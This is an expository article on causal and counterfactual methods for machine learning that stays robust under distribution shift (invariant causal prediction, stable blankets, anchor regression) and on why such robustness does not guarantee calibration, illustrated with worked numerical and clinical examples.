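# Causal and counterfactual methods for robust machine learning under interventions, and why they do not guarantee calibration

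## What do robustness under intervention and calibration mean?

Machine learning models learn from past data to predict outcomes in new cases. The usual guarantees hold when the new cases come from the same distribution as the past data. Often the distribution is different because someone has changed the system that produces the data, as when a hospital buys new software or surgeons adopt a better technique. Causal robustness methods use the theory of cause and effect to build predictors whose errors stay stable, or at least bounded, under such changes. Calibration is a separate property, and a predictor can have either one without the other. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the outcome occurs, so that 70% of the cases given a 70% risk turn out to have the outcome.

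In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced its software for intensive care records. The code for heart rate changed from 211 to 220045, and the other measurements got new codes too. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor et al. (2019) trained models on the hospital's earlier patients to predict death in intensive care, then tested them on later patients. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who dies gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who survives (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUROC of random forests, a standard type of model, fell by as much as 0.29. When the researchers merged the codes into clinical concepts, so that 211 and 220045 both counted as heart rate, the drop shrank to 0.06.

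AUROC measures only ranking, but a model's probabilities can become less accurate at the same time. *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data* compared cardiovascular risk models on patients from successively later years. Every model ranked patients less well as the gap in time grew, and calibration also worsened, most of all for heart failure. The comparison does not attribute the decline to any single change in practice. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* describes a case with a clearer cause. EuroSCORE, a score for the risk of dying after heart surgery, quickly became outdated because patients' outcomes improved so fast.

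New record codes changed the model's inputs, and better surgery changed the outcome. Most of the theory depends on distinguishing these two kinds of change, and causal models provide a way to describe the difference.

### Equations, interventions and environments

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, that compute each variable from its direct causes and a noise term. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, write the equations as assignments, $X_i := f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, U_i)$, where $\mathrm{PA}_i$ are the direct causes (the "parents") and the noise terms $U_i$ are independent of one another. The sign $:=$ means that the right-hand side determines the left-hand side, not the reverse.

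For an example, take the prediction of lung cancer from patient records. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, mention two inputs that a model might pick up, smoking habits and the marks that technicians put on X-rays. With invented numbers the system might look like this:

$$X_1 := U_1, \qquad Y := X_1 + U_Y, \qquad X_2 := Y + U_2.$$

Here $X_1$ is how much a patient smokes, $Y$ is the extent of the tumour and $X_2$ is the amount of marking on the film. Each variable is measured relative to its average, and the three noise terms are independent with mean 0 and variance 1 (normal, for convenience). Smoking is the only causal parent of $Y$, that is, the only variable in its equation. The marks are an effect of $Y$, but they help to predict it. The best predictor from both inputs is $(X_1+X_2)/2$, which has a mean squared error of 0.5, compared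 with 1 for the predictor that uses $X_1$ alone.

Hospital records contain many inputs like $X_2$, because clinicians order tests and treatments when they already suspect something. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of an early version of a widely used sepsis model. The model's AUROC was 0.62 on all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when the evaluators excluded predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment.

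Observing that $X_2 = 3$ is different from making $X_2$ equal 3. Among films that happen to carry 3 units of marking, the average tumour extent is 2, since heavy marking is a sign of a large tumour. If someone stamps 3 units on every film, the average tumour extent stays at 0. The notation do($X_2 = 3$) describes this intervention, which replaces the equation for $X_2$ with the constant 3 and leaves all other equations unchanged. For smoking, the average of $Y$ is $x$ both when $X_1$ happens to be $x$ and under do($X_1 = x$).

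An intervention is any change to the equation of one or more variables, and do($X = x$) is the extreme case, a *hard* intervention. A *soft* intervention changes the function or the noise, but the variable still depends on its causes, as when technicians become sloppier and $U_2$ gets a larger variance. A *shift* intervention adds an amount to the variable, so that $X_2 := Y + U_2 + a$ if a new technician adds $a$ units to every film. *Invariant Probabilistic Prediction* (Henzi, Shen and colleagues, 2024) allows the added amount to be random, and treats hard and shift interventions as cases of one general model in which a function transforms the inputs' noise.

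A counterfactual question is about a single case whose outcome is already known. An example is whether a patient would have suffered heart failure if she had started exercising a year earlier. To answer it, we infer the patient's noise values, hold them fixed, change the equation for exercise and work out the new outcome.

All this assumed that the noise terms are independent, which is false when there is a hidden confounder, an unobserved common cause of inputs and outcome. Suppose that people in dusty jobs smoke more and also get larger tumours because of the dust, and that the data don't include people's jobs. Then heavy smokers have larger tumours than smoking alone would cause, and the average of $Y$ among people with $X_1 = x$ no longer equals its average under do($X_1 = x$).

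Data on interventions usually arrive without a label for which equation changed. The analyst instead has data from several environments, or settings in which data were collected, each with its own distribution. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2020) gives the examples of ten countries and of successive blocks of time in economic data. It distinguishes the observed environments $\mathcal{E}$ from a larger set $\mathcal{F}$ that also includes unobserved ones, such as all the other countries or all future economic conditions.

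The mildest difference between environments is covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs changes but the distribution of the outcome given the inputs does not. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate it with altitude and temperature at weather stations. Austria and Switzerland have different mixes of altitudes, but stations at the same altitude should be about equally cold in either country. Some interventions on the inputs also change the distribution of the outcome given the inputs, so they are not covariate shift. If the population starts to smoke more, the distribution of $Y$ given $(X_1, X_2)$ stays the same, so that is covariate shift. If technicians start to add marks, the tumour equation stays the same, but the distribution of $Y$ given $(X_1, X_2)$ changes because the same amount of marking now goes with a smaller tumour. With hidden confounding, intervening on a causal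 parent can also change the distribution of the outcome given the inputs.

Bühlmann's theory covers environments that do not act directly on $Y$ and do not change the mechanism that leads from the inputs to $Y$. The inputs may otherwise change in any way. EuroSCORE's case violates these conditions, at least if the score's inputs do not record whatever made surgery safer, because a patient with the same inputs then faces a lower risk than before.

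### Robustness is relative to a set

A predictor's risk in an environment is its expected loss there, for instance its mean squared error. Its worst-case risk over a set $\mathcal{F}$ is the largest of these values, and a robust predictor is one that keeps the worst-case risk low. Ideally one would solve

$$\min_f \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\big],$$

where $X^e$ and $Y^e$ are the inputs and outcome in environment $e$ and $\ell$ is the loss. Bühlmann writes this for linear predictors and squared error. He also states that the coefficients of the causal parents solve it if $\mathcal{F}$ contains all environments that satisfy his two conditions, however strong the changes to the inputs.

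The word "robust" means little until we specify $\mathcal{F}$. In the smoking example, let $\mathcal{F}$ consist of shifts in the marks by any amount $a$ between −1 and 1. The predictor that uses both inputs has a mean squared error of $0.5 + a^2/4$, so its worst case is 0.75, which is better than the constant 1 of the predictor that uses smoking alone. If $a$ can range from −2 to 2, the two-input predictor's worst case rises to 1.5, and the predictor that uses smoking alone does better. If shifts can be any size, the two-input predictor has no finite worst-case risk.

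An intervention can also change the outcome's own equation. Suppose a new treatment shrinks every tumour by one unit, so that $Y := X_1 + U_Y - 1$, and technicians keep marking as before. The error of the predictor based on the causal parent doubles to 2, while that of the two-input predictor rises only from 0.5 to 0.75, because the marks still depend on the tumour. A causal predictor has an advantage only over sets of interventions that leave the outcome's equation unchanged, and a guarantee for one set does not necessarily extend to another.

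### Calibration, coverage and scores

Let $f(X)$ be the probability that a model states for a yes-or-no outcome $Y$, coded 1 and 0. Wald and colleagues call $f$ calibrated on a distribution if, for every value $a$ that it takes,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X) = a] = a.$$

With several environments, calibration requires the forecast probability to equal the actual outcome rate in each environment separately, not just in the pooled data. Suppose patients with a stated risk of 0.9 fall ill at a rate of 0.85 in one hospital and 0.95 in another. If the two groups are equally large, the forecast is exactly right on the pooled data but wrong in both hospitals.

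The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it for risk forecasts, one sorts the cases into bins by stated probability, takes the absolute gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights proportional to bin size. Take 1,000 patients and three bins:

| Stated risk | Patients | Deaths | Observed rate | Gap |
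|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 500 | 50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 300 | 150 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 200 | 130 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

The ECE is $0.5 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.15 = 0.06$. The average stated risk and the overall death rate are both 0.33, so a hospital that compared only these two numbers would find nothing wrong. *Perioperative risk scores* calls this check "calibration-in-the-large". The ECE can also miss errors, because errors within a bin can cancel. If the middle bin combined one ward with a death rate of 0.3 and an equally large one with a rate of 0.7, its gap would still be 0.10.

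A model can rank patients well and still give inaccurate probabilities. In *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, a thyroid cancer model kept an AUROC, which measures ranking, near 0.90 on outside patients, but about 61 events occurred for every 100 it predicted. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* describes hospital models whose AUROC stayed stable over the years while their calibration for delirium and sepsis changed.

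For prediction intervals, the analogous property is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. *Marginal* coverage is an average over all cases. *Conditional* coverage requires the stated level at every input value, so a 90% interval $C(X)$ must satisfy $P(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x) \geq 0.9$ for all $x$. The gap between the two can be large. If four fifths of patients are routine cases with 95% coverage and the rest are severe cases with 70%, marginal coverage is exactly 90%, but coverage for the severe cases is well below the stated 90%. Conformal prediction, which uses any model's errors on held-out data to construct prediction sets, guarantees marginal coverage.

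Calibration alone is easy to achieve. As Wald and colleagues point out, always forecasting the base rate is perfectly calibrated in a single environment. But this forecast does not help a doctor identify who is at risk, because it lacks *sharpness*. Sharp forecasts depart from the base rate and separate high-risk from low-risk cases.

Proper scoring rules reward both qualities at once. A scoring rule assigns a loss to a forecast distribution once the outcome is known. The expected loss from reporting $G$ when outcomes follow $F$ is $L(G, F)$. The rule is proper if $L(F, F) \leq L(G, F)$ for every $F$ and $G$, so that reporting the true distribution always minimizes expected loss. It is strictly proper if equality holds only when $G = F$. The Brier score is $(p - Y)^2$ for a stated probability $p$. If the true probability is $q$, its expected value is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is smallest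 at $p = q$. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability (or density) that the forecast gave to the outcome. It penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily than the Brier score does. When an event occurs that had a stated probability of 0.01, the Brier score is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1, while the log score is 4.6 and has no maximum.

The average Brier score splits exactly into parts. Group the cases by stated probability, and let group $k$ have $n_k$ of the $n$ cases, forecast $p_k$ and observed rate $o_k$, with $\bar o$ the overall rate. Then

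$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \tfrac{n_k}{n}(p_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} \; - \; \underbrace{\sum_k \tfrac{n_k}{n}(o_k - \bar o)^2}_{\text{separation}} \; + \; \underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{base rate}}.$$

For a calibrated forecaster $o_k = p_k$, so the middle term is the variance of the forecasts, or sharpness. (Forecasters call the term "resolution" when they don't assume calibration.) In the three-bin example, the Brier score is $0.0075 - 0.0556 + 0.2211 = 0.1730$. Forecasting 0.33 for everyone would remove both the miscalibration and the resolution, and worsen the score to 0.2211. Correcting the forecasts of 0.40 and 0.80 to 0.50 and 0.65 would remove only the miscalibration, and improve the score to 0.1655.

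Because the parts of the Brier score can offset each other, a model may perform differently on two groups of patients and still get the same score. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, trained mortality models on 7,762 patients from one hospital and tested them on later patients from that hospital and on patients from 204 others. The model whose inputs summarise how each patient's measurements changed over 48 hours had a Brier score of 0.0869 at the home hospital and 0.0868 elsewhere. But its AUROC was 0.870 at home and 0.819 elsewhere, and its calibration slope, which is 1 for a calibrated model, was 1.28 and 1.15 respectively. The death rate also differed (13.7% against 12.3%), which by itself changes the base-rate term from about 0.118 to 0.108.

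### Three properties that all go by the name of invariance

Bühlmann, Wald and colleagues, and Henzi and colleagues all write about invariance across environments, and they mean different things by it.

| Property | What has it | What is equal in every environment |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant set | a set $S$ of inputs | the whole distribution of $Y$ given $X_S$ |
| Invariant predictor | a predictor $f$ | the average outcome at each output, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)=a]$ |
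| Constant risk | a predictor together with a loss | the expected loss, $\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$ |

Bühlmann's notion of an invariant set involves no predictor. He shows that the causal parents of $Y$ form such a set as long as the equation for $Y$ and its noise distribution stay fixed and no hidden confounder links the noise to the parents. Wald and colleagues call a predictor invariant if each forecast corresponds to the same outcome frequency in every environment. A forecast of 0.9 fails their test if the outcome frequency is 0.85 in one hospital and 0.95 in another. It can pass if the frequency is 0.8 in both, although it is then miscalibrated in both. Henzi and colleagues call predictions invariant when their risk is constant, which constrains only the average loss in each environment.

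In the smoking example all three properties hold, which may be why people confuse them so easily. As long as interventions act only on smoking and marks, $\{X_1\}$ is an invariant set, $f = X_1$ is an invariant and calibrated predictor, and its mean squared error is 1 in every population. Constant risk fails if tumours vary more among people further from average smoking, as in $Y := X_1 + X_1 U_Y$. Then $\{X_1\}$ is still an invariant set and $f = X_1$ is still invariant and calibrated, but its mean squared error is the average of $X_1^2$, which is 1 in a population where smoking has variance 1 and 4 where it has variance 4.

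Not every predictor built on an invariant set is itself invariant. Suppose a model's only input is how much a patient smokes, and it predicts a risk of 0.3 for every smoker and 0.05 for everyone else. Even if the risk at each level of smoking is the same in two hospitals, patients with a predicted risk of 0.3 will have a higher rate of disease in a hospital where most smokers smoke heavily than in one where most smoke lightly.

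Constant risk is the easiest of the three for a useless model to achieve. A model that predicts a probability of 0.5 for every patient has a Brier score of exactly 0.25 in every environment, regardless of interventions on the inputs or the outcome. Its risk is the same in a hospital where 20% of patients fall ill as in one where 70% do, but its forecasts are miscalibrated in both.

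## Which inputs keep their relation to the outcome under intervention?

An outcome's causal parents keep their relation to it under any intervention that leaves the outcome's own equation alone. That equation has the form $Y := f(X_{\mathrm{PA}}, U_Y)$, where $U_Y$ is noise. When the parents have the value $x$, the outcome is $f(x, U_Y)$. If $U_Y$ is independent of the parents, the outcome's distribution in these cases depends only on $f$ and the distribution of $U_Y$. An intervention on another variable changes neither, though it can change how often the parents take the value $x$. The argument fails when there is a hidden confounder, because $U_Y$ is then not independent of the parents.

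The result is stronger when the noise is additive. If $Y := g(X_{\mathrm{PA}}) + U_Y$, where $U_Y$ has mean zero, then the predictor $g(X_{\mathrm{PA}})$ differs from each outcome by exactly $U_Y$, so its mean squared error equals the noise variance in every environment, however much the inputs change.

The outcome's effects have no such protection. In the smoking example, tumour extent is $Y := X_1 + U_Y$ and the technicians' marks are $X_2 := Y + U_2$. Suppose a hospital records the marks but not smoking, and all three noise variances are 1. Then $X_2$ has variance 3 and covariance 2 with $Y$, so the best rule is $\tfrac{2}{3}X_2$. Its error is $\tfrac{1}{3}Y - \tfrac{2}{3}U_2$, which has a mean square of

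$$\tfrac{2}{9} + \tfrac{4}{9}\,\mathrm{Var}(U_2).$$

Now let the technicians become sloppier, so that $\mathrm{Var}(U_2)$ rises from 1 to 4:

| Rule, fitted when Var($U_2$) = 1 | Error when Var($U_2$) = 1 | Error when Var($U_2$) = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| marks only, $\tfrac{2}{3}X_2$ | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| smoking only, $X_1$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| both, $(X_1+X_2)/2$ | 0.50 | 1.25 |

Predicting the average tumour for everyone would also give an error of 2.00. The marks still contain information (a refitted rule would use the coefficient 1/3 and have an error of 1.33), but the old coefficient is wrong for the new data. As with small shifts in the marks, the rule that uses both inputs beats smoking alone if the change is small enough, here while $\mathrm{Var}(U_2)$ is below 3. Anchor regression makes use of this advantage for shifts of limited size.

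### Finding the parents by testing for invariance

In practice the analyst rarely knows which inputs are the parents. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, proposed to look for them by reversing the argument above. If the parents form an invariant set, then the sets that look invariant across environments contain evidence about the parents. Their method, invariant causal prediction, works as follows for a linear model:

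1. Take a subset $S$ of the inputs, starting with the empty set.
2. Test whether one regression of $Y$ on $X_S$ fits every environment, with the same coefficients and the same distribution of residuals.
3. Keep $S$ if the test does not reject this at level $\alpha$, say 5%.
4. Repeat for all subsets, and report only the inputs that belong to every set kept.

The method guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, every reported input is a causal parent. The true set of parents is one of the sets tested, and a valid test wrongly rejects it with probability at most $\alpha$. If the test accepts the true set, the intersection of all accepted sets contains only true parents. The method needs no correction for the number of subsets tested, because it can report a false parent only if it rejects the true set.

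Suppose two hospitals differ only in $\mathrm{Var}(U_2)$, which is 1 in the first and 4 in the second. With enough data, the test rejects $\{X_2\}$ because the coefficient on marks is 2/3 in the first hospital and 1/3 in the second. It also rejects $\{X_1, X_2\}$, where the weights are 0.5 and 0.5 in the first hospital and 0.8 and 0.2 in the second. It keeps $\{X_1\}$, but it also keeps the empty set because tumours have the same distribution in both hospitals. The intersection of these two sets is empty, so the method reports nothing. If smoking varies more among patients in a third hospital, the distribution of tumours changes there, so the test rejects the empty set and the method reports smoking.

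The environments have to differ in the right equations, although the analyst does not need to know which ones changed. Peters and colleagues point out that an analyst cannot identify any causes from identical environments.

The guarantee makes the method conservative, so it often finds very little. Bühlmann describes an application to yeast, with measurements of 6,170 genes in 160 ordinary samples and 1,479 samples in which experimenters had deleted a single gene. The ordinary samples formed one environment and the deletions the other. The method treated each gene in turn as the outcome and reported only 8 significant findings across the thousands of genes. Of these, 6 were strong effects when checked against deletions held out from the analysis, which is a good hit rate.

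The method also tends to return no inputs when its assumptions fail. Typically, no subset passes the test if the environments directly affect the outcome, or if the test assumes a linear relation and the true one is strongly nonlinear. The guarantee is weaker when there are hidden confounders. Under a further technical assumption, the returned inputs are causes of the outcome, but some may be indirect causes.

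The 95% confidence applies to the list of causes, and the method's intervals are for the coefficients, so neither gives a prediction interval for future outcomes. With 10,000 patients, an ordinary regression of tumour extent on smoking would estimate the coefficient as 1 give or take 0.02. An interval that contains 95% of individual tumours would still have to extend about 1.96 on either side of the prediction, and finding that width requires knowing the distribution of $U_Y$. The reported list also may not be a good set of inputs for a predictor, because it may contain only some of the parents, and an incomplete set of parents need not be invariant.

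### Effects that nobody interferes with

Using only the parents can waste information. Suppose the patients also have a blood test $X_3 := Y + U_3$, where $U_3$ has variance 1 and no intervention changes how the blood responds to the tumour. The rule $(X_1 + X_3)/2$ then has an error of 0.5, half that of smoking alone, whatever the technicians do to the marks.

*Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (Pfister, Williams and colleagues, 2019) gave the general version of this idea. The outcome's *Markov blanket* consists of its parents, its direct effects and the other parents of those effects. In a single environment, these inputs make all others redundant. The *stable blanket* excludes each direct effect whose own equation an intervention may change, along with everything downstream of it. It consists of the outcome's parents, the remaining direct effects and the other parents of those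 remaining effects. In the example, the stable blanket is $\{X_1, X_3\}$.

The other parents of an effect belong there because they help to interpret it. Suppose the blood test also rises with age, so that $X_3 := Y + X_4 + U_3$, where age $X_4$ has variance 1. A model that has the patient's age as an input can subtract it and keep its error at 0.5, but without age the error is 0.67.

Without a causal graph, the analyst has to use the data to find stable inputs. Pfister and colleagues use *stabilized regression*, which fits a regression on every subset of inputs and averages the fits, giving large weights to subsets that are predictive and stable across the observed environments. They require only the average outcome given the subset to stay the same, not the whole distribution, so the spread of outcomes around the prediction may still differ between environments. This matters to anyone who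 wants a prediction interval as well as a point forecast.

### When people respond to the predictor

Interventions can also come from the people whose outcomes a model predicts, who may change their inputs in response to it. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that predicts claims from a car's safety features and its colour. Both correlate with claims, but only safety features affect them. A customer who can get quotes online may install safety features, which lowers the premium and the risk, or buy a car of another colour, which lowers only the premium.

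In the *prediction-intervention game*, a leader (the insurer) first commits to a prediction function, and a follower (the customers) then chooses the intervention that suits them best. The leader must know which inputs the follower can change, but doesn't need to know exactly what the follower wants. The follower can make an input depend on additional variables, as long as this creates no causal loop, but cannot change the equation that determines the outcome.

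The discarded inputs are the direct effects that the follower can manipulate and everything downstream of them. The central lemma is that, among predictors that don't use these inputs, the conditional mean given the stable blanket has the lowest risk in every environment. The stable blanket is therefore at least as good as the parents under any fixed intervention. The result holds for squared error and, when the outcome is yes-or-no, for any strictly proper scoring rule.

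This does not yet settle the game, because the follower may choose a different intervention for each predictor. Kühne and colleagues prove that the stable blanket still does at least as well as the parents against two kinds of follower. If the follower wants to maximize the leader's error, the lemma applies directly: an error that is no larger in any environment is no larger in the worst one. The second kind wants a high (or low) average prediction, minus a cost that does not depend on the predictor. For any invariant set $S$ the average prediction equals the average outcome,

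$$\mathbb{E}_e[f_S(X)] = \mathbb{E}_e[Y],$$

so the follower faces the same incentives whether the leader uses the parents or the stable blanket. They make the same choice, and the stable blanket is then at least as accurate. The equation also means that customers as a group can lower their average quote only by actually lowering their claims.

For other followers, the leader can predict better by using only the parents. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the follower sets a switch $X_1$ to 0 or 1. The probability of the outcome is 1/2 when the switch is off and 1/3 when it is on. A second input, $X_2 := X_1Y$, reveals the outcome only when the switch is on. This follower prefers predictions whose average square is small. If the leader uses only the parent $X_1$, the follower turns the switch on and the leader's Brier score is 2/9. If the leader also uses $X_2$, the follower leaves the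 switch off, so $X_2$ is useless and the score worsens to 1/4.

A separate theorem gives a condition under which predicting from the stable blanket has the lowest worst-case risk among all predictors, including those that use manipulable inputs. Roughly, the follower must be able to make the discarded inputs uninformative. Suppose the outcome is a fair coin toss and a sensor copies it. The follower controls a switch that at worst makes the sensor wrong 10% of the time, and may set the switch after seeing the outcome. The stable blanket is empty here, so its predictor always gives 0.5, with a Brier score of 0.25. A predictor that assigns 90% probability to the sensor's reading scores 0.09 or lower whatever the follower does, so using the sensor gives a lower worst-case risk even though the follower can tamper with it.

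Discarding an input that people can manipulate can make predictions less accurate for some of them, as credit scoring illustrates. Some US "credit repair" companies sell applicants a place as an authorized user on a stranger's well-managed credit card account. This adds the account's history to the applicant's record without changing how the applicant repays debt. Kühne and colleagues cite an estimate that one such account moves 28% of subprime borrowers into a higher credit-quality segment. FICO, which develops credit scores, announced in 2007 that its next model would ignore authorized-user accounts, but it only reduced their weight after warnings that excluding them might break the law. In research that Kühne and colleagues cite, excluding these accounts made no statistically detectable difference to overall accuracy but reduced accuracy for people with two or fewer accounts of their own.

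Another test used a physical device, a light tunnel with infrared and visible-light sensors. The follower could manipulate two sensors and tried to lower the average prediction. It succeeded only against the model that used all inputs, which also had the largest error when the follower had many interventions to choose from. But the stable blanket derived from the tunnel's published causal graph omitted two useful sensors, and tests on the training data contradicted independences that the graph implied, perhaps because background light affects all the sensors. A version of stabilized regression for classification, which used three training environments and no graph, selected those two sensors and had a lower error. The test covered only one device with 49 possible interventions, so it is weak evidence of how often a causal graph will be misleading.

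### Starting from a causal graph

An analyst who knows the graph can keep more information than the stable blanket does. In *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2022), the analyst marks the arrows in the graph that may change between environments. The distribution of the outcome given some inputs is stable if the outcome's own mechanism is stable and no information flows between the inputs and the outcome along a path with a marked arrow.

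One example is predicting sepsis from demographics, vital signs and a lactate test. Clinicians order the test partly because they suspect sepsis, and their ordering habits differ between hospitals, so the analyst marks the arrow from sepsis to the test order as one that can change. The analyst can then remove the arrow's influence in three ways.

The simplest approach is to drop inputs. The model then can't use either the lactate test order or its result, since a result exists only if someone ordered the test.

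A second approach keeps the result but treats the order as an intervention, as if someone had imposed the test regardless of the patient's condition. Suppose 2.3% of patients have sepsis, a hospital orders the test for 80% of septic patients and 20% of others, and a certain lactate value is five times as likely with sepsis as without. By Bayes' rule, the order multiplies the odds of sepsis by 4 and the value multiplies them by 5, so an ordinary model gives a tested patient with this value a risk of 32%. The interventional model leaves out the factor of 4 and gives 10.5%. That is the correct risk at a hospital that tests everyone, but it is too low at the original hospital, where 32% is correct.

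The third approach, which is counterfactual, replaces the local ordering habits with those under which even the best model would perform worst, and trains the predictor for that case. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that, for bounded losses such as the Brier score, this achieves the lowest possible worst-case risk, which the interventional predictor in general does not.

The researchers compared the approaches on 278,947 patient visits that began in one hospital's emergency department, simulating 100 other ordering policies by reweighting the test cases. All three stable models beat an ordinary model once the link between sepsis and ordering weakened enough or reversed. The counterfactual model's Brier score was almost constant across policies. Its worst-case score was the best, but only slightly better than that of the interventional model, which might be preferable on average. The counterfactual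 model did worse than the interventional one when the researchers scored the same models by log loss, so robustness under one proper scoring rule may not carry over to another.

All of this depends on having the right graph. If one arrow is missing or reversed, a distribution that looks stable can be unstable, and with many variables nobody can draw the whole graph with much confidence. Algorithms can learn part of the graph from data, but usually several graphs fit the data equally well. One can then look for a distribution that is stable in all of them, though there may not be one.

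### Where these guarantees stop

An intervention on the outcome itself defeats both the parents and the stable blanket. Du and Xiang (2022), in *An Invariant Matching Property for Distribution Generalization under Intervened Response*, show that something can still be done if the outcome has at least one effect among the inputs. In their example

$$Y = aX_1 + X_2 + N_Y, \qquad X_3 = Y + X_1 + N_3,$$

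where the coefficient $a$ changes between environments and $X_1$, $X_2$ and the noise terms have variance 1. If $a$ is 1 in the training data and 3 in a new environment, the parent-based rule $X_1 + X_2$ has an error of 5. An ordinary regression on all three inputs does better, with 1.5, because $X_3$ reflects the change. But the best predictor for every value of $a$ is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[X_3 \mid X_1, X_2] - X_1 + \tfrac12 X_3,$$

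whose coefficients do not involve $a$. The first term comes from a regression of $X_3$ on $X_1$ and $X_2$ within the new environment, which requires a batch of its inputs but none of its outcomes. The error is 0.5. This works in a linear model in which only coefficients in the outcome's equation change. If the outcome's noise variance can change arbitrarily, Du and Xiang regard the problem as much harder, and they leave that case out.

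Inputs outside the training range cause a different problem. Invariance guarantees that the relation between parents and outcome stays the same, but we can't learn that relation from the data where there are none. If nobody in the data smokes more than two packs a day, a straight line and a line that levels off at two packs fit equally well, but they give very different predictions at four packs. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, distinguish interventions that keep the inputs within the training range from those that extend it, and prove that the second kind requires strong assumptions about the shape of the function. Their method assumes that the function continues in a straight line beyond the data.

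The same work covers hidden confounders. With additive noise, the function $g$ through which the inputs cause the outcome has the same mean squared error under every intervention on the inputs, even if a confounder links the inputs to the noise. It also has the lowest worst-case risk over these interventions. But ordinary regression does not recover $g$ when there is such a confounder. The method of Christiansen and colleagues requires an instrument, a variable that affects the inputs and has no other connection to the outcome.

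Even within the training range, a set of inputs can be invariant across the observed environments but not in a new one. Suppose every hospital in the training data has the same technicians, and only smoking differs. Then $\{X_1, X_2\}$ passes any test of invariance and predicts better than $\{X_1\}$. Invariant causal prediction is safe here because it returns the intersection of the two sets, $\{X_1\}$. An analyst who picks the most predictive invariant set will choose $\{X_1, X_2\}$, which includes the marks, and the model will fail at a hospital with different technicians.

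Small samples have the same effect. Let $\mathrm{Var}(U_2)$ be 1 in one hospital and 1.2 in another, with 100 patients in each. The weight on the marks differs by about 0.05 between the two hospitals, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.07, so the test will usually fail to reject $\{X_1, X_2\}$. Low power makes invariant causal prediction more conservative, because each extra set it keeps can only shrink the intersection. But low power is a risk for someone choosing a predictor, because failing to reject invariance in a small sample is weak evidence that invariance holds.

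Splitting the same data into more environments does not help either. In *Continuous Invariance Learning*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) split 50,000 coloured images of handwritten digits from two environments into as many as 1,024. The test accuracy of two methods for learning invariant features fell to about 50%, which is close to guessing between the two classes. With so few images per environment, random differences between the environments obscured the real ones.

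## What can be guaranteed when interventions are limited in strength?

Predicting from the causal parents gives the lowest worst-case risk when interventions on the inputs can be arbitrarily large. Most real changes are smaller, and protecting against extreme ones reduces accuracy the rest of the time. This trade-off arose with the technicians' marks, and hidden confounding creates it even with a single input.

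Let $H$ be the dust from the earlier example, which raises both smoking and tumour extent. Cheap cigarettes ($A$) make people smoke more too, but affect tumours only through smoking. With invented numbers,

$$X := A + H, \qquad Y := X + H,$$

where $X$ is smoking, $Y$ is tumour extent, and $A$ and $H$ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The records of new patients contain $X$ but neither $A$ nor $H$. (If they contained $A$, the formula $2X - A$ would predict $Y$ exactly.) A linear rule $bX$ makes the error

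$$Y - bX = (1-b)A + (2-b)H.$$

If cigarette prices start to vary more, so that the variance of $A$ becomes $s^2$, the mean squared error is $(1-b)^2s^2 + (2-b)^2$.

The causal coefficient is 1, because each extra unit of smoking adds one unit of tumour. With $b = 1$ the error is 1 whatever happens to prices. Least squares gives $b = 1.5$ and an error of only 0.5 on the training data, because it also uses heavy smoking as a sign of a dusty job, which the causal rule does not. But at $s^2 = 25$ the least-squares error is 6.5.

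### The anchor regression objective

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, proposed a compromise between the two rules. An *anchor* is a variable that nothing else in the system affects and that creates differences within the training data, such as a cigarette price, a date or a hospital label. The analyst needs it for training but not for prediction. Let $R = Y - X^\top b$ be the prediction error, and let $P_AR$ be the part of it that a linear regression on the anchors can predict. With all variables measured relative to their averages, anchor regression chooses the $b$ that minimizes

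$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - P_AR)^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_AR)^2\big].$$

The first term is the part of the mean squared error unrelated to the anchors. The second is the part that varies systematically with them, weighted by $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 1$ the terms add up to the mean squared error, so the method is least squares. A larger $\gamma$ more heavily penalizes rules that predict too high at some anchor values and too low at others.

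In the example $P_AR = (1-b)A$, so the objective is $(2-b)^2 + \gamma(1-b)^2$, which equals the mean squared error at $s^2 = \gamma$. It is smallest at $b = 1 + 1/(1+\gamma)$, which is 1.5 for $\gamma = 1$ and 1.2 for $\gamma = 4$, and approaches 1 as $\gamma$ grows.

| Rule | Error at $s^2=1$ | Error at $s^2=4$ | Error at $s^2=25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| least squares, $b=1.5$ | 0.50 | 1.25 | 6.50 |
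| anchor regression with $\gamma=4$, $b=1.2$ | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1.64 |
| causal, $b=1$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

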